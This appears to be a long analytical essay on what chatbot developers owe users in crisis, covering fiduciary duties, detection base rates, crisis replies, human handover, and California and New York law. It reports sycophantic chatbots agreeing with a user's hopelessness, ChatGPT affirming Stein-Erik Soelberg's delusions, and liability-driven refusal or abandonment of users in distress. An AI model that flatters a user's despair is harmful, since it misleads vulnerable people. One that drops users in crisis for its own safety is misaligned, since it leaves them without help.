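If a company can be blamed for helping people in crisis badly but not for refusing to help them, it may decide to refuse. It could, for example, end every conversation in which a user sounded desperate. Its records would then contain very few harmful replies, but those users would be on their own, and the ones with nobody else would lose the most.

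Withdrawal can hurt users even when the company means well. Lange describes Replika users who came back after the company removed sexual role-play in 2023 and found their companions "cold" and "distant". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion apps, describes users who depended on a companion to manage difficult emotions. A new model could make the companion seem like somebody else, even though the account and old conversations remained.

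This is a strong objection to blaming a company whenever one of its users comes to harm, but a much weaker one to a duty to take reasonable care. We don't blame a doctor every time a patient dies, but we would blame one who dropped a patient for becoming too ill. An app that has encouraged someone to confide in it for weeks, then cuts her off when she finally says how bad things are, has probably made her worse. A company that doesn't want to deal with people in crisis should make that clear before users come to depend on its app.

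### Confidants and counsellors

People can acquire duties by taking on a role. If a neighbour offers Mara weekly counselling, he can't excuse careless advice by saying he has no licence. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that companies take on an adviser's responsibilities when they design chatbots to behave like human advisers. Erickson points out that a chatbot, unlike an ordinary tool, gives guidance on almost any part of life and adapts it to the person. The duty would fall on the companies that design and offer the chatbot, so the argument doesn't require a program to have duties.

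This argument supports a duty to help as well as a duty not to make things worse, because a counsellor who only avoids doing harm isn't doing the job. But a lot depends on what the app has offered to be. Hairdressers listen to people's troubles without agreeing to look after their mental health. When Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT to be her therapist, it accepted and introduced itself as Harry. OpenAI hadn't sold it as a therapist, but a hairdresser who agreed to be a client's therapist would have taken on some of the responsibility.

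A company doesn't know its users the way a doctor knows a patient. A doctor can examine Mara, read her records and notice that she has lost weight. The app had only her messages, but it had three weeks of them, and she may have told it more than she would tell a doctor in a ten-minute appointment. Its developer can fairly say that the app shouldn't try to diagnose her. But the app's limited information about Mara and her sister was also a good reason for it not to tell her that staying away was kind.

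### From information fiduciaries to chatbots

Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, so they have to put their patients' and clients' interests first. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) proposed similar duties for some online companies, because people have no choice but to trust them with sensitive information. A lawyer may not use a client's secrets against the client, and Balkin thought these companies should be held to the same rule. The duties would depend on the service a company provides and how much dependence it encourages, so Facebook's would not be exactly the same as a psychotherapist's.

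Balkin later named three duties, of confidentiality, care and loyalty, in an essay whose abstract was posted on a law blog (*Fiduciaries*, 2020). Hartzog (2023) and two colleagues recommended such duties to the US Senate for companies that deploy language models, with more protection for people who are more exposed. They were mainly concerned about companies exploiting personal data. Mara's complaint is a little different, since the app used her secrets to please her when it should have protected her, but nobody sold them.

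Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that the idea can work, since the directors of a company like Facebook already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with those of users. In *Symposium*, a post introducing the article, they add that Facebook provides a communications network, whereas doctors and lawyers provide individual judgement. They also fear that the fiduciary label would distract lawmakers from what they see as the real sources of harm, Facebook's business model and market dominance.

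Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that company law doesn't give directors conflicting duties to users and shareholders. Directors have to pursue profit within the law, so if the law required loyalty to users, they couldn't break it to please shareholders. Tuch also argues that a strong temptation to serve oneself is a reason to impose fiduciary duties, as lawmakers have done in finance.

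Tuch seems right about the legal point, and some of the criticism applies less to chatbots than to Facebook. Chatbots give people individual advice, and many users of companion apps pay for them, whereas Facebook's paying customers were advertisers. But a subscription doesn't remove the conflict. If Mara made up with her sister, she might stop needing the app, and the company would lose a customer.

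A contributor to the LPE Project, which hosted the symposium, takes a middle position, treating the fiduciary idea as a model for legislation rather than a relationship that courts can enforce. Even if no court ever calls a developer a fiduciary, it would still matter morally whether the developer has encouraged Mara to trust it with her interests.

### How a design can commit a developer

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, offers a detailed answer to that question. It covers fewer companies than Balkin's proposal, because it applies only to AI assistants that people use over an extended period. The argument runs as follows:

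1. The developer makes continuing decisions about matters central to a user's welfare, such as how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes.
2. The user can't protect herself from bad decisions, because she can't inspect the training or the tests.
3. As she confides in the assistant and adapts it to her needs, she comes to rely on the developer's judgement.
4. This isn't enough to make the developer a fiduciary, since an employer also has power over its staff. The developer must also have undertaken to act in her interest, openly or by implication, and she must reasonably rely on that.
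5. A developer can give such an undertaking through design. An assistant built for support or companionship shows concern for the user and invites her to depend on it. Fiduciary law can hold people to such an undertaking even if their contract denies it.
6. The developer therefore owes her the duties of a fiduciary.

Lange lists three signs of a strong undertaking: the purpose of the system, how much it invites people to disclose, and how long the developer means them to use it. A companion app clearly qualifies. On this account, a general assistant also qualifies if someone has used it for months and given it custom instructions and personal details. A first-time user probably wouldn't be covered. A developer and a deployer who share control of the system also share the duties.

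Lange's fifth step is the most disputable. It is convincing for an app that presents itself as Mara's friend, but less so for an assistant that is merely polite. A developer could object that warmth is only a manner of speaking, since a friendly shop assistant also seems concerned for us and we don't conclude that the shop has promised to put our interests first. But we can see what a shop assistant is trying to sell us, and she doesn't ask about our worries every night for three weeks.

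If the argument succeeds, the developer has four duties.

| Duty | What it requires | What it could mean for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not putting the company's interests above the user's | The developer can't keep the app agreeable just to keep her subscribed |
| Care | Making competent and informed decisions | It has to study what weeks of agreement do to people like her |
| Candour | Telling the user what she needs to know to protect herself | It has to make clear how readily the app agrees |
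| Good faith | Changing the app only for purposes that fit the relationship she entered | It can't remake the app to suit its own view of how she should live |

A breach doesn't require harm. A trustee who puts a client's money into her own business has been disloyal even if the investment does well. The assistant also has to be candid in its replies, because a notice at sign-up isn't enough. Lange expects users to forget the notice or assume it doesn't apply to the present conversation.

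The duty of loyalty raises Khan and Pozen's objection again. According to Lange, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, and otherwise stop it from affecting decisions, for example by separating the team responsible for engagement from the team that designs the assistant's behaviour. If neither is possible, the fiduciary must give up the activity. Lange accepts that the conflict is especially hard to neutralise in commercial assistants, because engagement is closely tied to what developers train them to achieve. The critics may therefore be right that some business models are incompatible with a duty of loyalty, but a company that can make money only by being disloyal to people in distress has a weak claim to stay in business.

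### The duty to find out

If Mara had reread her conversation, she would have found one kind reply after another and no sign of the harm building up. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of chat logs from people who had come to harm, in which more than 70% of the messages showed sycophancy. We can't estimate how common such harm is from those logs, because they leave out people who weren't harmed.

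The developer can compare many conversations, which may reveal what no single one could. Suppose 2% of users with ordinary settings tell the app within a month that they have broken with a relative, compared with 3% of those who chose "never argue". An employee who read 50 conversations from each group might find one case in the first and one or two in the second, and would see no pattern. With 10,000 conversations from each group, we would expect 200 cases and 300 cases. The typical chance variation in that gap is only about

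√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 22

A gap of 100 is therefore very unlikely to be chance. It wouldn't prove that the setting caused the breaks, since people in a family quarrel may be more likely to choose that setting. But it would give the developer good reason to investigate, and neither Mara nor her doctor could have discovered the gap.

Lange concludes that the duty of care includes a duty to know. A developer that could detect a pattern of harm and doesn't look is in breach, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. The failure to look is itself the wrong, which goes further than saying that ignorance is no excuse once somebody is hurt. This rule makes sense, though it may seem harsh, because a developer can't know whether a harm is preventable until it has found it. Even if it couldn't fix the app, it could have warned people.

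Lange proposes four measures:

1. Monitor the whole population of users for patterns of harm that emerge over long use.
2. Set the thresholds for concern according to users' interests, and watch for gradual drift as well as sudden crises.
3. Write down in advance what will happen when a pattern appears, including who is responsible and how to escalate the problem.
4. Have independent reviewers check the monitoring decisions and any claim that better monitoring would cost too much.

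The reviewers would have no commercial ties to the developer. They would see its data and cost estimates, and could publish their findings. This outside review is the most important measure, because a duty to make reasonable enquiries means little if the company alone decides what is reasonable. A developer that calls monitoring infeasible but never lets outsiders check that claim hasn't met Lange's standard.

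Observing users this closely has drawbacks for them. Lange admits that a duty to know gives the developer power over users, because the developer must observe them more closely. Ifländer and colleagues warn that detecting people's emotions can itself violate their privacy and lead them to control which emotions they show. If Mara thought the app was assessing her, she might stop telling it how she felt.

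Privacy is a weaker objection to finding patterns, which takes only anonymous counts, than to helping individuals. To help Mara on a particular night, the company has to pick out her conversation. Someone could therefore accept a duty to find patterns and still object to software that scans every conversation for signs of danger.

A developer might try to escape the duty by building a system in which it can't detect harm, and say that it did so for privacy. Lange accepts this defence if privacy was the real reason. If the developer chose the design to avoid knowing about harm, it has evaded its duty. Its motives may be mixed, and its lawyers will make sure that the documents mention privacy, so the data it still collects may be better evidence. If it deletes the conversations that could reveal harm but keeps detailed records of what brings people back each evening, privacy probably wasn't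 the reason.

### When care becomes control

A company that takes responsibility for its users' welfare may start to decide how they should live. In one of Lange's examples, a developer makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for people. The developer expects to lose engagement, and it announces the change with its reasons. The new version overrides some users' own instructions. Lange thinks this breaches good faith, even though the developer wasn't greedy, careless or secretive, because those users never gave it authority to improve them. A trustee does something similar if she invests competently but chooses investments to suit her own ideology.

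This protects Mara's "never argue" setting against a developer that simply thinks adults should hear more criticism. It doesn't protect the setting once the developer has reports of harm, because nothing in Lange's example suggests that the old version was hurting anyone. Many cases will fall in between, and a company can easily mistake a user who disagrees with it for one whose judgement is impaired. Lange suggests that independent reviewers check these decisions too.

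It would be better to ask users beforehand. In community mental health care, some people write an advance directive, a document describing how they want others to treat them in a crisis. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) proposes that chatbot users do something similar, recording what their crises are like, which sources of help they prefer and which relationships they value. While she was well, Mara might have instructed the app that if she ever called herself a burden, it should remind her that the feeling had passed before and suggest ringing her sister.

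Many users will never write a directive, and some will already be unwell when they first open the app. The developer then has to guess what they would want, which gives it more reason to choose measures a user can easily refuse. Wrongly suggesting that a user ring someone restricts her freedom much less than wrongly locking her account.

### What mirroring reveals

If an app's replies grow gloomier as a user's messages do, the developer can't claim that nothing in those messages revealed how the user felt. Similarly, a barman who always knows when his regulars want another drink can't plausibly say that he never notices when they are drunk.

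A developer could test how well its app's replies already indicate a user's despair. Suppose it writes 1,000 messages, each in a despairing and a neutral version, and the app replies gloomily to 80% of the despairing versions and 10% of the neutral ones. Flagging the gloomy replies would then catch 80% of the despairing messages and wrongly flag 10% of the neutral ones. The developer might be able to build a better detector, but it can't claim that it has no way to detect despair.

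However, a gloomy reply doesn't show that the app could have distinguished Mara's crisis from an ordinary bad evening. A model can match a user's mood without classifying it. Detecting despair also isn't enough to detect danger, since many people who write despairing messages are in no immediate danger and some who are in danger write calmly.

Mirroring therefore adds most to the duty not to make things worse. The app's replies already depend on the user's mood, and the developer can change how without collecting more information about her, so privacy is no reason to leave the app as it is. Mirroring adds less to the duty to help, because the developer would still need to work out who was in danger. But it removes one excuse for not trying, and it is also one of the features that lead people to rely on these apps.

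## Noticing a crisis, replying to it and calling in human help

Whatever the reason a developer owes care to a user in crisis, that care involves several steps. The developer's system has to notice the danger, reply to it, continue or end the conversation, bring in another person if necessary, and follow up afterwards. It can do one of these well and another badly.

### Why most alarms are false

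OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company called these figures initial and warned that they might change significantly, but researchers were still citing them in late 2026.

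ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

true flags = 0.95 × 1.2 million ≈ 1.14 million

false flags = 0.01 × 798.8 million ≈ 7.99 million

share of flags that are right = 1.14 / (1.14 + 7.99) ≈ 12.5%

Only about one in eight of the detector's flags is right. It wrongly flags a small share of the people who aren't in danger, but they outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 700 people who aren't in danger.

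The developer could set a stricter threshold. If the detector then caught 70% of true cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, about half its flags would be right, but it would miss 360,000 people a week instead of 60,000. The true numbers are also uncertain, because OpenAI's 0.15% figure comes from a detection system that makes mistakes, and the figure leaves out people who only hint at what they are thinking.

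There are seven false flags for every true one, so an automatic response is worth making only if it helps a person in danger more than seven times as much as it harms a person who isn't. Some responses easily pass this test and others clearly fail it.

| Response to a flag | Harm if the flag is wrong | Does one right flag in eight justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop agreeing with hopeless claims | Almost none | Yes |
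| Ask directly about suicidal thoughts | A moment's awkwardness | Yes |
| Show a helpline number and keep talking | Some annoyance | Yes, if the wording is kind |
| Alert someone the user chose in advance | Lost privacy and a worried friend | Only after a trained person has reviewed the conversation |
| End the conversation or lock the account | The user loses support she may rely on | No |
| Send the police | A frightening visit, perhaps a forced hospital stay | No |

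Asking directly also makes a flag more likely to be correct. Suppose nine in ten of the people in danger confirm it when the chatbot asks, and one in ten of the others give an answer that sounds like confirmation. That leaves 1.03 million true flags and 0.8 million false ones, so more than half of the flags are now correct. But 114,000 people in danger have denied it, so the chatbot shouldn't go back to agreeing with everything after a "no".

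No detector can reliably predict who will die. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quote a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would kill themselves over the next couple of years. In one British analysis, clinicians had judged 88% of patients who later died by suicide to be at low or no immediate risk when they last saw them. A developer therefore isn't careless just because its system failed to predict a death, but it has much less excuse if the system ignored what a user plainly wrote.

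### When the hints are weeks apart

Mara told the app that she was a burden, and later that she had stopped seeing her sister, but never that she wanted to die. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a theory that feeling like a burden and feeling disconnected from other people can together lead to a desire for suicide. By the third week Mara had given the app signs of both, in separate messages.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested whether this matters. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote a 21-message conversation in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook or how to answer a friend. They added five remarks that hinted at depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each in a mild, medium and strong version. The remarks either all came in the last message or appeared one at a time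 in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. They gave almost the same answers whether the remarks came together or were spread out.

The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations on six models. The table shows how often the last reply met the support workers' standard.

| Model | Hints in one message | Hints spread out |
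|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, so its 3% doesn't mean that it ignored nearly everyone. But its suggestions were usually weaker than the support workers wanted. Grok 4.3 didn't acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of these conversations.

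The researchers tested the models in June and July 2026 without the hidden instructions, memory and safety software that companies add to their apps, so the apps may do better. They also used a Claude model to grade the replies, which could have favoured the two Claude models tested. One researcher graded 80 replies herself and her grades closely matched the Claude model's, but that is a small sample. These limitations are less likely to explain the gap between the two versions, because each model received the same hints in both.

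One explanation Peart and colleagues suggest is that developers give their models different instructions. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to protect a user's interests, even by raising things the user hasn't asked about. OpenAI's guidelines instruct its models never to override what the user or developer has asked for. The experiment can't show that these rules caused the difference. But if they did, a request such as "never argue" could make matters worse, because it gives the app a reason to ignore the remarks that should raise concern.

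OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company has tried to fix the problem of scattered hints with "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In its own tests on suicide and self-harm, safe replies improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The work also focuses on acute danger, such as a harmless-looking request that becomes alarming in light of earlier messages, whereas Mara never asked the app for anything dangerous.

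### Refusing with a number or staying engaged

When a user says she is thinking of suicide, a chatbot can end the conversation and show her a helpline number, or it can respond to what she said and keep talking. Saltz and Leibowicz compared companies' public policies as of February 2026 and found that they differed. Google's Gemini was meant to show crisis resources without continuing the conversation. ChatGPT offered sympathy and calming exercises and encouraged the user to seek professional care. Claude's developer used software that displayed a crisis banner.

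A fixed message has advantages. Clinicians can check the wording beforehand, the message can't drift into agreeing with a user's despair, and it sends the user to trained people. It is also a sensible way to refuse requests for dangerous information.

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that refusals of this kind mainly protect companies from liability. A teenager who is opening up for the first time may take a standard helpline message as a rejection and not try again. They propose modelling chatbots on community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders who have learned to recognise a crisis, ask about it, and connect people with support. Such a chatbot would ask the user how much danger she was in and help her find a manageable next step, such as practising a crisis line call with the chatbot.

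Seven of the paper's 14 authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, and two work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention. Microsoft could benefit from one of the proposals, legal protection for developers that follow agreed guidelines. The argument may still be right, but the paper offers no experiment comparing the two kinds of reply, so we should treat the argument as a reasonable proposal from people with an interest in it.

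*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* provides some evidence of what users want. The researchers surveyed 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support, about half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. They asked everyone to rank six replies to a person who says he is thinking of killing himself and partly wants to. The most popular reply acknowledged what he had said and then showed standard crisis resources. People disagreed about connecting him to a human straight away, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

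People at greater risk were less keen on being given resources and handed over to a human. The researchers scored how much each person preferred this to continuing the conversation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was +1.30 among people with no recent suicidal thoughts, +0.54 among those with some, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk. These are opinions about an imagined case, and what people in danger want isn't always what would keep them safe. But a company that designs its crisis reply by asking healthy people may end up with one that the people who need it will avoid.

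The survey also gives some reason to doubt that a helpline number is enough. Participants whose chatbots suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely than other participants to report contacting a professional or someone they trusted. Those whose chatbots suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of reporting that they contacted someone they trusted. But people with supportive friends may have received that suggestion more often, so we can't be sure that it made the difference. Still, the number of referrals is a poor measure of care, and this applies to the more than 100 that OpenAI counts in Adam Raine's case.

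The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since the most popular reply in the survey combined acknowledgement with crisis resources. A developer could show the helpline number every time and still have the chatbot respond to the person. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so a company isn't at fault merely because some psychiatrist would have preferred another reply.

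A good reply would have supported Mara without agreeing that she was a burden. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that skilled clinicians accept a patient's pain but gently question distorted thoughts. For example, they might ask someone who feels like a burden, "can we look at the evidence for that together?" The question mildly breaches "never argue", but it isn't an attack. It might also have helped, since the survey paper cites experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them. Those experiments didn't involve people in crisis, so the app couldn't have promised Mara that her sister would be glad to hear from her.

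A failed reply is usually easy to recognise. The chatbot may repeat the same message whatever the user says, offer sympathy but no next step, or agree that things are hopeless.

### Staying in the conversation or stopping

A chatbot can refuse to give dangerous information, stop a role-play or put aside the task it was helping with and still keep talking to the user, just as a helpline volunteer can decline to discuss methods of suicide without hanging up. Ending the conversation is much harder to justify. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that cutting off a user in crisis may itself be harmful, and Kaveladze and colleagues want conversation to remain possible when the user sees the chatbot as her best available resource.

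The best argument for stopping is that the chatbot may get worse as it goes on. Suppose each reply has a 99% chance of being safe and the replies are independent. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation of 200 is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A chatbot's replies aren't independent of one another, and one clumsy sentence seldom does grave harm. But a developer whose chatbot keeps a person in crisis talking for hours needs evidence that its safeguards still work after that long. OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. That is encouraging, though OpenAI designed and scored the test itself.

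Staying with a user in crisis can also become a way to keep her talking to the chatbot. In the survey, people whose chatbots often encouraged them to keep talking to the AI tended to rely on it more, though we can't tell from the survey whether the encouragement or the reliance came first. A developer could reduce the risk by having the chatbot talk with the user until she has a next step and then help her take it.

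Changing character is also awkward. Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a young person whose chatbot has spent months playing a zany alien friend. Suddenly turning the alien into a counsellor would be jarring, but having it respond to a suicidal crisis in character would be inappropriate. They recommend designing the change with users and clinicians. One simple solution would be to tell users, when they first choose a character, that the chatbot will stop playing it if they seem to be in danger.

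### Handing over to a person

Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to the American public broadcaster NPR. The problem for someone in her position is that the people who would help don't know about these thoughts.

Clinicians try to arrange a "warm handoff", in which one helper directly connects the patient with the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found this significantly more effective than electronic referral for teenagers with depression or anxiety. They knew of no AI company that connected suicidal users directly to human support. A chatbot could still do something similar on a small scale, such as helping Mara write a two-line message to her sister and asking whether she wanted to send it.

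A user can also choose a person in advance. In May 2026 the company announced a system of this kind in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It works as follows:

1. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation herself.
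3. Trained staff review the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour.
4. If they agree that it looks serious, the contact receives a short message explaining that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. It doesn't include any of the conversation.

This seems a good compromise. The user decides whom to trust, which matters if her family is part of the problem, and a person checks each flag before anyone receives a message. Its main weakness is that people must set it up while they are well enough to think of it. They can also remove the contact later. Mara might have named her sister in the first week and removed her in the third.

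Human review is also hard to provide on a large scale. If staff spent five minutes on each of the 9.1 million weekly flags in the earlier example, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact reviewers as a small team, though they handle only users who have signed up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group at the company can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. A company that promises human review should publish how long people wait for it.

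When the user is a teenager, the person called in to help is usually a parent. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that the company may notify parents in rare cases where its system and reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings and defends the way it links accounts.

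The 450 prompts triggered only two alerts, but this doesn't give a failure rate because not every prompt called for an alert. The lack of alerts after explicit talk of suicide is more worrying, since parents who have switched on alerts may assume that nothing is wrong if they don't receive one. Parents who never link their account to their child's get no alerts, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

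Calling the police is the most drastic form of handover. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that did this for users who might harm themselves. OpenAI gave privacy as its reason in August 2025. Some people avoid helplines because they fear a forced hospital stay, and police visits can be dangerous for members of some minorities. In the survey, one woman who used AI for support said nobody could watch her husband, who has Alzheimer's, if a hospital admitted her. If chatbots routinely called the police, people like her might stop confiding in them too. But refusing in every case also seems wrong. If a user has given her address, says she has already hurt herself and then stops replying, most of us would want somebody to call an ambulance.

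### Following up

A friend who sat up with you on a terrible night would probably ask how you were the next day. A chatbot can do the same only if the developer lets it remember. One that greets the user as if nothing had happened has failed at this step. A participant in the survey described feeling worse when ChatGPT forgot what they had told it.

Remembering a crisis creates a privacy risk, because a record of someone's suicidal thoughts is extremely sensitive. The survey paper suggests summaries that users can inspect, correct or delete. That would suit most people, though someone in danger might delete the warning signs. OpenAI's safety summaries avoid some of the privacy problem by being temporary and narrow. A chatbot would also fail Mara if it treated her as a patient for months because she had one bad week.

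The developer should also follow up by finding out whether users who received a crisis message came back, told anyone, or said that it had helped. Otherwise it can't distinguish a message that leads people to a helpline from one that just makes them close the app.

### What California and New York require

Two American states have turned part of this into law. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for suicidal thoughts, suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services when they express such thoughts. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

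Since November 2025, New York's law has required reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, as well as referral to crisis services. The state's attorney general enforces it. In Britain, general assistants have so far fallen outside the Online Safety Act's narrow definitions, according to Peart and colleagues.

Peart and colleagues criticise both American laws for covering only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and so missing distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. Mara expressed no thoughts of suicide or self-harm, so her app could have obeyed both laws while agreeing for three weeks that she was a burden. California's annual count of referrals won't reveal such cases, because a company that misses a crisis makes no referral.

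One argument for the narrow rule is that a company can write a reply to an explicit statement, test it and prove that it works, and a court can easily decide whether the user received it. A law that punished companies for missing hints might lead them to interrupt everyone who sounded sad. Lawmakers could instead require companies to test their chatbots on scattered hints and publish the results, which would put pressure on the worst performers without making every missed hint a violation.

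### When the danger is to someone else

A user's wish for privacy counts for less when she threatens another person. The best-known case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could easily identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her.

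The California Supreme Court ruled that when therapists determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, they must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the person or telling the police. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." A dissenting judge feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists, so that fewer would get treatment and more people would get hurt. The rules now vary between American states, and some allow therapists to warn but don't require it.

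It isn't obvious that the *Tarasoff* rule should apply to a chatbot company. The court relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and perhaps no one at the company has read the threat. False alarms would also be a bigger problem than they are for therapists. If one user in 100,000 is planning violence, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would produce 7,600 true flags and about 800,000 false ones among 800 million users. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct, and the rest would include novelists, gamers and people who are furious with their boss. Automatic warnings would frighten many people who weren't in danger and could ruin the lives of users who had threatened no one.

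But a company can have a duty to warn without having to send warnings automatically. When trained staff have read a specific and serious threat against someone they can identify, they are in much the same position as the psychologist. OpenAI's August 2025 policy, quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz, was that it "may" tell the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. That wording leaves the decision to the company, and it is hard to see why the company should be free to do nothing once its reviewers have found such a threat.

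The killing of Suzanne Adams shows that a chatbot's replies to a user matter, as well as whether it warns anyone. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Soelberg, 56, had become convinced that his 83-year-old mother was spying on him and trying to poison him. He had posted many of his ChatGPT conversations online. In them, the chatbot accepted his suspicions and told him that his risk of being delusional was "near zero". The executor of his mother's estate sued OpenAI that December.

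The conversations quoted in news reports mainly show Soelberg accusing his mother, not announcing a plan to kill her. If the rest are similar, it may be unfair to say that OpenAI should have known she needed a warning. The stronger complaint is that ChatGPT told a frightened man he was right, which it could have avoided without breaching his privacy or predicting violence.

**The Florida State University suit** raises the duty to warn more directly. Law360 reports two defences, that OpenAI couldn't have known the gunman's plans and that it had no duty to warn. These are different because a company might have a general duty to warn but no way of knowing about the danger in a particular case. A mass shooting may also have no identifiable victim to warn in advance, although the company could still tell the police.

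The widow of a man who died in the attack alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and argues that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If she can prove that OpenAI knowingly or carelessly gave him such help, the company would bear considerable responsibility even if it had no duty to warn anyone. Similarly, a shopkeeper who may have no duty to report a suspicious customer still has no right to help him plan a crime.

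A third lawsuit comes closest to *Tarasoff*. A woman alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and encouraged him to send her death threats. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports her claim that OpenAI's software flagged and shut down his account in August 2025, but a human reviewer restored it the next day, although the logs contained the names of people he was targeting. She also says the company failed to act when she reported him. OpenAI says it suspended the account in April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. A judge temporarily ordered the company to keep it blocked.

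If her account is accurate, most of the usual excuses fail, because the software had detected a problem, a person had reviewed it, and the likely victim had identified herself. The case would also show that human review can introduce mistakes as well as remove them. OpenAI could have protected her without revealing anything he had written, by leaving his account closed. A company should generally take such steps first, and break confidentiality only when a person has confirmed a serious threat and milder steps are unlikely to be enough.

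### A checklist, applied to Mara

The table lists questions an investigator could ask a developer about these steps. Some of the answers for Mara's app are visible in her conversation, but only the company could provide the others.

| Step | Question for the developer | Mara's app |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Did you test hints spread over weeks as well as explicit statements? | The company would have to show its tests, but three weeks of hints had no visible effect on the replies |
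| Notice | Do you know how many people your detector misses and how many it wrongly flags? | Only the company knows |
| Reply | Does the app stop agreeing with hopeless claims and ask about them? | No, it agreed that keeping her distance would be kind |
| Stay or stop | Can the app keep talking while dropping an instruction that has become dangerous? | It kept talking, but never made an exception to "never argue" |
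| Hand over | Does it help the user reach somebody she trusts? | It encouraged her to avoid her sister |
| Follow up | Does it return to earlier signs of trouble? | It brought up the idea of being a burden again, but never as a reason for concern |
| Danger to others | Do trained staff review serious threats, and can they act on them? | Not relevant, because she threatened nobody |
| Outside checks | Can independent testers confirm your answers? | Only the company knows |

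The developer doesn't have to get everything right. Nothing Mara wrote would have justified calling the police or contacting her sister without permission, and her hospital stay was probably impossible to predict. The developer's worst failure was in how the app replied. It could have stopped agreeing that she was a burden and asked whether she was safe. If she had been safe, she would have lost almost nothing by being asked.

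## Sharing out responsibility and making amends

Probably nobody at the developer decided that the app should never ask Mara whether she was safe. Raters preferred warm replies, a product manager wanted the app to follow instructions, an engineer added memory, and an executive approved the release. In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought we should judge each official by what that person contributed, and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused it, rather than put all the blame on whoever was in charge or spread it evenly over everyone.

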